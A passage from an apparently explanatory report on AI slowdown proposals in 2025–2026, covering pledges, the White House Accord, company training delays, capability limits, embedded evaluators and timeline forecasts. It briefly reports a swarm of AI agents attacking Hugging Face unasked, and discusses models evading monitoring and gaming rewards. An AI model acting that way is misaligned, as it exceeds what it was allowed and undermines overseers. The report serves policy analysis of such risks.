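The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, also organised by the Future of Life Institute, went further than the pause letter. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. This gave campaigners a clear demand, with no end date and no need to set a limit on parameters or operations, but the statement named no body to judge when scientists had reached consensus. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but none of the heads of the leading developers did,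 and the statement placed no obligation on their companies.

### From testing to pacing

In January 2026 Amodei ruled out slowing AI development substantially because authoritarian countries would continue. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published by his company, Anthropic, called for a law requiring frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage an independent evaluator. The law would have given the public more information about the danger without limiting how fast companies could develop AI.

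The White House would not accept even a modest delay that month. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that a draft order would have given the government 90 days of voluntary access to new models before release. After industry lobbying, President Trump signed an order that limited this access to 30 days. David Sacks, who had opposed the draft, called the change "a game changer" because developers could comply without holding back releases.

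On 12 September Amodei asked for a slowdown after all. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and proposed three steps:

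1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

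The leaders of the other top American developers (Altman at OpenAI, Musk at xAI and Demis Hassabis at Google) agreed with him within a day, according to Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's plan to go public, a delay that would cost the company something if he followed through. Martin, a former Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, with neither Anthropic nor OpenAI willing to slow down without some assurance that the other will too.

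Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were less receptive. Before they met in Washington on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). He added that the Department of Justice was a sufficient guardrail. A Chinese government spokesperson had already dismissed Amodei's proposal as unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competition. Xi was milder. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes him as wanting AI to stay "always under human control".

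So the companies supported the second step, but the government whose help it needs did not, and neither government supported the third.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the meeting but did not sign.

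Each signatory promises to monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor will check it again, and an independent board committee will oversee both. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still meet its commitments.

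More than two months later, the White House and the companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim for the board committee to meet by that January date to review compliance. Separately, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal task force is to report on the opportunities and risks of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October.

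Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which leaves companies free to ignore it. Most of the Magdeburg students broke similar unenforceable pledges when they didn't know the point at which disaster would begin. None of the Accord's signatories promised to slow down. The Accord could help a later slowdown mainly because, by 2027, each of the six companies may have an outsider on site who could tell whether it has stopped a particular activity.

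### The incident hotline and other plans

The September summit produced one agreement between governments, under which the United States and China will set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue about risks and benefits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) cites a White House fact sheet, which also records that the two leaders will call the technology "super intelligence". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirms the channel and the dialogue but still calls the technology AI.

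In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had announced who would answer the hotline or what would follow an alert.

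A hotline doesn't slow AI development, but it could keep a government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack by its rival, which was the danger in RAND's cyberattack exercise. It might also make a later agreement easier, since a government that admits an accident gives its rival a reason to believe what it says later. Neither effect is certain, because a government may prefer to hide an accident that reveals how advanced its models are.

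Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objects that the bill would criminalize today's AI. Defining what to ban is difficult, because a ban on only finished superintelligence comes too late, while a ban on precursors has to describe something that may already exist.

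The bill has not become law. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), and that should improve the bill's chances of a hearing. But Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Casar has also named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the new Congress. That ban has a better chance because Amodei also wants a law against AI building its successor without people, though he would restrict much less of the research.

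On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. His office wants it to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote the Compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the Compact could reach further than an agreement among democracies. The proposal includes no limit on how capable AI may become.

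### The delays that happened

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, disclosed the pause on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that it came "at a real competitive cost". They did not quantify the cost or say how long the pause lasted. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so some work on its best models must have resumed within about two months. The company may also have used the idle chips for its other models, as it did in August when it tightened security around Astra.

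OpenAI paused alone, and Altman and Brockman complain that they make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would have solved this problem by requiring OpenAI to notify its rivals, who would then have had to pause related work.

Anthropic's delay is better documented. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic first wants to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its parameters, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Small-scale research continues. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work, mainly from the teams that make models more capable or run them, and is moving more than 100 others. Diario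 TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, and that Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic postponed the run out of caution or would have done so anyway because its chips or data weren't ready. The transfers are stronger evidence of caution, because a company that only wanted to look careful would be unlikely to take more than 100 skilled people off other work. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. If so, that could cost more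 than the training delay, because it postpones revenue directly.

Anthropic's shares, first sold to the public earlier in November, rose 5 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. AI shares had fallen in September, after the heads of several companies called for a slowdown at once. A single day's trading is weak evidence, but the pattern fits the idea that investors fear a general slowdown more than a short delay at one company.

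The six-week delay is small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR examined the company's internal data and found that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the company makes 104 weeks of progress a year, measured at its earlier pace. If it stopped for six weeks, it would still make 92. Six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter of the two delays that Amodei hopes for.

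Google has shown even less sign of slowing. Freedom Bunker counted four Gemini 4 models that it released between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing top models in the autumn, and both told critics that they had promised to moderate the pace of their work, not to halt it.

### A waiting period for self-improvement

Anthropic is also testing a rule aimed at recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, nobody there may use the model for research to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt once the company has judged the model safe to use internally. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps design the next.

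How much a waiting period slows research depends on how often new models arrive. If a developer finishes one every 90 days, a 14-day rule still leaves the newest model 76 days to work on its successor. A 60-day rule leaves 30 days, and a 90-day rule leaves none, so people and older AI have to do all the work on each new model. If models arrive only once a year, a 90-day wait takes away a quarter of the time. A fixed wait therefore slows the loop most when the loop is running fastest, like the control rod in a nuclear reactor that Amodei compares it to.

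The rule has two gaps. Developers can keep using the previous model, which may be nearly as good. They could also split one large improvement into several small ones and argue that none advances the frontier enough to count. Whoever enforces the rule would need a way to measure capability.

### Two proposals for limits

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed limits on capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made his proposal in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Anews dates to 22 November. Altman and Brockman adopted the proposal eight days later, the same day Amodei published his principles for a law.

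| | Amodei | Pachocki, Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | A qualified government agency | Developers, by common agreement |
| How to measure capability | Left to the agency | Perplexity, together with other tests |
| What a developer must do to pass a limit | Make the model as safe and secure as its abilities require | At first, show that people can monitor the model |
| What happens to a developer that ignores it | The government can block training, internal use or release | Nothing specified |
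| Numbers proposed | A wait of 60 to 90 days, but no capability levels | No limit yet, though Pachocki expects new abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70 |

Amodei's other principles cover risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it. A dangerous model could do harm, or help to build a worse one, before any customer sees it. He would apply the rules only to frontier companies and let states pass stricter ones.

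The main advantage of Amodei's plan is that it could be enforced. A voluntary limit like OpenAI's protects nobody from a developer that refuses to join, and OpenAI itself says that caution puts a company at a disadvantage. But OpenAI's plan could be faster, because developers could agree on a numerical limit within weeks, if competition law allows them to agree at all, while Congress may take years.

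Neither plan includes a permanent ceiling. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that the limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. He also wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

### Is perplexity the right measure?

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage that it didn't see in training and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and there are N of them, then

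log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code, where GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of 40 percent for the correct token. A model that scored about 0.76, or 47 percent, began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another.

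Pachocki favors perplexity as the measure because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Developers can test only for abilities they have thought of, but perplexity falls whether or not they know what to look for. He expects surprising new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks AI could bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027. He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will pass until they have reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

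Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, objected on 4 December that perplexity reflects only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and this can greatly increase its abilities without improving its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on an index of capability that Anthropic uses internally:

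| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar observation about OpenAI's graph, in which pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If developers had answered the 2023 letter by agreeing never to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have built nearly everything they released before 2026.

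Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure, as people usually do once a number becomes a target. A limit on pretraining alone might push them towards more reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. He would test finished models, check whether they can evade monitoring, measure how much AI speeds up research, place auditors inside the companies, and have developers wait before using a new model to build its successor.

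These figures are a strong argument against using perplexity alone, but neither Pachocki nor his colleagues proposed that. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning and is hard to compare between laboratories that test on different text. Kaplan's alternatives test finished models, so they can miss abilities that nobody has thought to test. A limit that applied as soon as a model passed either a perplexity threshold or a test threshold would be harder to evade than one based on a single measure.

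A limit on training compute would be easier to check, but it would now miss many models. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many of them with far less. The largest publicly known training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a limit set just below that would not restrict most of those models.

### What inspectors could check

A joint slowdown depends on whether each developer can find out what the others are doing. Embedded evaluators are the most promising method so far. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors work inside the largest banks. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. The company cannot veto their reports but can remove narrow passages from them. In November, OpenAI made agreements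 with METR and three other organisations, each with a defined scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both companies for letting evaluators in but finds that neither gives them the full access an employee has, because each has trade secrets to protect. Anthropic also removed a lot from the published version of METR's earlier study of how fast the company was advancing, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the cuts were justified because a full account of what was speeding up the research would show rivals how to go faster. This concern is serious, so the public will often have to trust the evaluators' conclusions without seeing their evidence.

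An evaluator with good access could check whether a company has paused a large training run by comparing the company's records of which programs occupy which chips with the electricity the data centre uses. But the records have to be nearly complete. Suppose a company has the equivalent of a million H100 chips running at 40 percent of full speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about 2.9 million chip-days. The company has 90 million chip-days in 90 days, so an evaluator who accounted for 95 percent of them would leave 4.5 million unexplained, more than enough for the run. To detect such a run reliably, the evaluator would need to account for at least 97 percent.

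Restrictions on research are harder to verify than restrictions on training runs. Researchers can test ideas for the next model in small experiments that look like any others, and a pause on large runs may leave them more time and chips for these experiments. If the pause ends, a company that kept doing this research could catch up quickly. Anthropic's 14-day rule raises a similar problem. An evaluator can check computer logs to see who used the new model, but has to judge whether a project was really safety research, and a better way of making a model follow instructions may also make it more capable.

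Evaluators can also inspect only the companies that admit them. No Chinese developer signed the Accord, and nobody has made a viable proposal for putting American inspectors inside one. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks on the scale Amodei describes call for more than an agreement among democracies. It recommends a United Nations verification process based on experience with arms control, and a body outside any single coalition with the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Arms inspectors did learn to work between enemies, but the negotiations took years, and missiles and warheads were much easier to count than AI experiments.

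### Objections from both sides

Critics of pacing suspect the motives of the companies that ask for it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules suited to developers with large legal teams would let the leading companies write the law and keep competitors out. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies partly answers the first objection, though any of them would face the full cost of compliance on reaching the frontier. Amodei's first essay gives the critics stronger support, because he wrote there that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead.

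That sentence also helps explain Beijing's reaction. Amodei wants China to join a slowdown while the United States continues to deny it advanced chips and chip-making equipment and limits its remote use of data centres. To China, this looks like an offer to stay behind permanently. The United States could make the offer more attractive by relaxing some controls in return for inspections, but Amodei wants to keep the controls because they allow the country to slow down without losing its lead.

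American opponents have the reverse fear, that pacing would let China catch up. The risk depends on the length of the delay. Amodei thinks the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay by every American developer would use up between 12 and 23 percent of it. The extra year or two he hopes for would use up all of it, unless China slowed down too or the export controls held it back further. Pacing by democracies alone can therefore allow some months of safety work, but probably not as much as he thinks would greatly reduce the danger.

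Delaying AI could also lead to more deaths. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would prevent even a tenth of the world's 170,000 daily deaths, postponing it by a year would result in about 6 million more deaths. This is a strong objection to a long moratorium on all AI, but a much weaker one to the delays that have happened, because medical researchers can still use existing models, and a drug still has to go through trials however quickly AI designs it.

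Other critics think pacing is far too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Casar responds to Amodei's second essay with another call for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control". Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead a race to the top in safety, and that it draws others into both races. If superintelligence is dangerous however carefully people build it, building it two years later with better auditors helps only if people learn in that time that they should stop.

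Amodei answers that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz asks how the company would find out that it was wrong. Altman and Brockman have similarly promised that OpenAI would forgo superintelligence rather than surrender human control over the future. Neither company has said what evidence would make it stop for good, so for now outsiders could not tell whether it was breaking its promise.

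Since 2023, developers have delayed their work by only weeks or months. The main delays are a pause of unknown length at OpenAI and a postponed training run at Anthropic that is due to begin in January. They show that voluntary restraint is possible despite competition, since both companies held back while rivals continued. But they affect only when superintelligence might arrive. No leading developer is known to have given up the goal of building it, and both companies paused so that they could continue more safely.

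## Forecasts and probability estimates

Forecasters' published dates for what sounds like the same event range from next year to the next century. They disagree less than this suggests, because they are often answering different questions. Small delays also matter more to some forecasts than to others. A six-week delay could decide whether a forecast for the end of 2027 comes true, but it makes no real difference to a forecast for 2050.

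### Definition, date, condition and "never"

Few forecasters make predictions about superintelligence itself. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A machine could do this and still be far less capable than the best humans, so the answers give at most an earliest date for superintelligence.

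Many forecasts also estimate when superintelligence will arrive if no war, ban or disaster interrupts research. These estimates are useful, but they leave out the delays that such events could cause.

Survey results also depend on whether forecasters could answer "never". Suppose half of a group expects superintelligence in 2040 and the other half expects that it will never be built. If the form accepts only years, the second half must invent a distant date or leave the question blank, and the published average won't reflect their view. Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire had a box for "never", but many later ones don't.

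### What AI researchers expected in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Roussel and colleagues take their figures on catastrophic risk from this survey. The researchers answered in October 2023, almost a year before the first reasoning models appeared.

One survey question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave it a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50 percent date was 2060.

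Respondents were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption" and to "think feasibility, not adoption". These instructions exclude wars, disasters and the possibility that people could build such machines but choose not to use them. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether a ban would count as a disruption. The year 2047 is therefore an estimate of when the technology could exist if nothing seriously disrupts science.

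The results also could not reflect a respondent's belief that the machines might never exist. Grace and colleagues took three points from each respondent, such as the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years, and fitted a type of curve that always rises to 100 percent in the end. Someone who saw a 30 percent chance that the machines would never exist could say 70 percent for the fiftieth year, but the curve would keep climbing after that.

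The answers depended heavily on the wording. When the researchers were asked about the full automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the 50 percent date was 2116, 69 years later. For this question, they weren't told to assume that science would continue undisrupted, and they had first been asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues suggested that the gap might partly reflect an expectation of disruption, or the effect of thinking through examples, but they don't know the cause. Even for the same milestone, people who named the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent put it 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

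The 2023 survey of researchers covered superintelligence indirectly. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60 percent chance within 30 years. Many researchers therefore thought it quite possible that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take more than a generation.

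### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

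The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25 percent, by 2050 at 50 percent and by 2065 at 75 percent. The institute's headline gives 2050 as the median forecast without stating this assumption. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80 percent gives an overall chance of about 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. These overall figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

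The remaining 20 percent includes outcomes such as a permanent ban and an AGI that arrives after 2100. It also includes an AGI that a government builds and keeps secret, because a system must be on sale to count.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises an earlier question, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of 2030. If 60 percent of a panel chooses a scenario, that doesn't mean the scenario had a 60 percent probability. The AGI question is better in this respect because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

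On Metaculus, a website where volunteers compete to forecast events, the median date for general human-level AI was 2039 in 2023 and had moved to 2031 by 2025, according to Grace and colleagues.

The shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would be close to superintelligence, though it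 need not outperform the experts by a large margin.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's finding that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounts for around 80 percent of the acceleration, so they estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They then extrapolated in several ways, and most of the results fell between early 2027 and the middle of 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods extend the same recent burst of progress, much of it measured at one company. METR would also not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3, which would make the case for 2027 much weaker. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also expects fast progress but thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50 percent.

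| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Milestone | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in Grace and colleagues | Oct 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | No major disruption to science | 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus | 2025 | General human-level AI | None | Median 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Apr–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | None for the 80%; arrival before 2100 for the date | 80% before 2100, median 2050 |
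| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as it can, a condition that is easy to miss. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group had not been clear about whether it was forecasting what will happen or what is technically possible.

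To get an overall probability from such a forecast, we need two more numbers:

overall chance = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival if slowdown)

If the chance of arrival before 2028 is 50 percent without a slowdown (the middle of the group's range) and 10 percent with one, then a 20 percent chance of a slowdown gives an overall chance of 42 percent, and a 60 percent chance of a slowdown gives 26 percent. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore disagree widely about the date because one of them thinks governments are more likely to slow development.

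### Will governments step in?

Between 19 May and 10 June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that this will happen by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. Panelists who expected it early pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to new powers under the EU's AI law. Those who expected it late thought companies' own restraint would take the place of government action.

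Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because the models had already been released, but the government intervened sooner than many of the panelists might have expected.

A rule against releasing a model is weaker than a moratorium, because a developer that can't sell a model can still use it to build the next one. The panel's 50 percent estimate is therefore probably well above the chance that frontier training halts by 2030. A government willing to block a release might go further after an accident, but the survey doesn't measure how likely that is.

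Forecasts about bans are also easy to misread. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) points out that people who ask what will happen if some event occurs usually want to know what the event would cause, which a conditional probability doesn't measure.

Suppose that AI is equally likely to be close to superintelligence or far from it. If it is close, governments get frightened and the chance of a ban is 60 percent. If it is far, the chance is 10 percent. A ban lowers the chance of superintelligence by 2035 from 90 to 50 percent if AI is close and from 10 to 5 percent if it is far. A good forecaster would then put the chance of superintelligence by 2035 at 44 percent if there is a ban and 35 percent if there isn't, because bans happen mostly when AI is close to superintelligence. A ban makes superintelligence less likely in both situations, but a reader could easily conclude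 the opposite from these two forecasts.

### Carlsmith's two factors

Some forecasters divide the question into parts, estimate the probability of each and multiply the results. Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which assigns probabilities to the premises of an argument for catastrophe. The report concerns AI that makes plans, understands its situation and can outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. AI could meet this description without being superintelligent.

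In 2022, Carlsmith saw lack of capacity as a much bigger obstacle to building the technology than lack of motive. He gave a 65 percent chance that building it would be possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80 percent chance that, if so, there would be strong incentives to build it. Together these give a 52 percent chance that both conditions hold. Of the other 48 percent, 35 points come from the technology not being feasible in time and 13 from people having no strong reason to build it, perhaps because simpler tools would do the same job.

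Both numbers look low now. Companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and the largest ones have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, most of it on AI. But strong incentives to build something don't guarantee that people will build it. Dozens of countries had strong incentives to acquire nuclear weapons but still have none. To turn Carlsmith's 52 percent into a forecast that someone will build such AI, we would have to multiply it by the chance that nobody prevents it, which his first two premises don't include.

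### Ten factors for 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put prevention into their calculation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, were entering an essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10 to 45 percent. Sanders worked at OpenAI, so this was not an outsider's dismissal. They multiplied ten factors, each conditional on the ones before it:

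| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Someone invents cheap, good robots and makes them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
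| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4 percent. The last five factors, which concern derailment, multiply to about 38 percent. The first five multiply to about 1.1 percent, so the estimate would be only that high even if nothing could derail AI development. It is so low because of the essay's view of the technology, above all the 16 percent it assigns to cost.

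Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 62 percent chance that some event would delay transformative AGI past 2043 even if it was otherwise on track. Deliberate restraint (regulation and AI-caused delay) and misfortune (war, pandemic and depression) contribute almost equally, since the chance of avoiding each group is about 60 percent. An event counts as derailing AGI in this calculation even if it only delays it past 2043, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave AGI a substantially higher chance after that date.

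Their definition requires much more than superintelligence. AI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, on a large scale and at human cost or less. A single machine that surpassed every scientist but cost a million dollars an hour and had no robots would not qualify. If we drop the factors for cost, robots and mass production, their remaining estimates multiply to 9 percent. We should probably also drop the factor for delay caused by AI, because they imagine an expensive superintelligent AGI warning people to slow down, which could happen only after superintelligence had been built. That raises the result to 10 percent.

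### The ten factors in December 2026

The cost estimate has held up worst. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. They estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve at most a hundredfold within 15 years. But the nine copies of Claude that beat two human researchers on Anthropic's training problem cost about $18,000 for five days, or $17 an hour each if they ran around the clock. This was a single task that suited AI, but it shows that a machine doesn't need to match the brain's supposed number of operations to do skilled work cheaply. The chip supply has also grown quickly, and the probability for the algorithms factor should be higher than 60 percent after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

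The derailment factors are harder to assess. By December 2026 China had not invaded Taiwan, and neither a pandemic nor a depression had interrupted the investment boom. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected governments to act once computers could think and talk, but the main American measure so far is a page of voluntary commitments. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic came from the companies' own caution, which the table does not list as a factor.

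Three and a half years without a derailment don't refute a forecast that covers almost 20 years. If the risk were spread evenly over the period, getting this far would raise the chance of avoiding derailment until 2043 from 38 to only about 45 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also thought war and regulation would become more likely as AGI came closer, so most of the risk they had in mind may still lie ahead.

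### What goes wrong with long products

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that "any framework that multiplies ten probabilities together is almost fated to produce low odds." They defend their framework by arguing that every factor is necessary and that they estimated each probability conditional on the earlier ones. This is the right approach, but it is hard to carry out.

Multiplying the average chances of several steps gives too low an estimate when success at one step makes success at the others more likely. Suppose the future is equally likely to be favourable to AI, with each of five steps having a 90 percent chance, or unfavourable, with each having a 30 percent chance. Each step then has a 60 percent chance on average. Multiplying these five chances gives 8 percent, but the probability that all five steps succeed is 30 percent, because the successes occur together in the favourable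 future. To avoid this mistake, a forecaster estimating the fifth step has to assume that the first four have succeeded, which raises its probability from 60 percent to about 89 percent.

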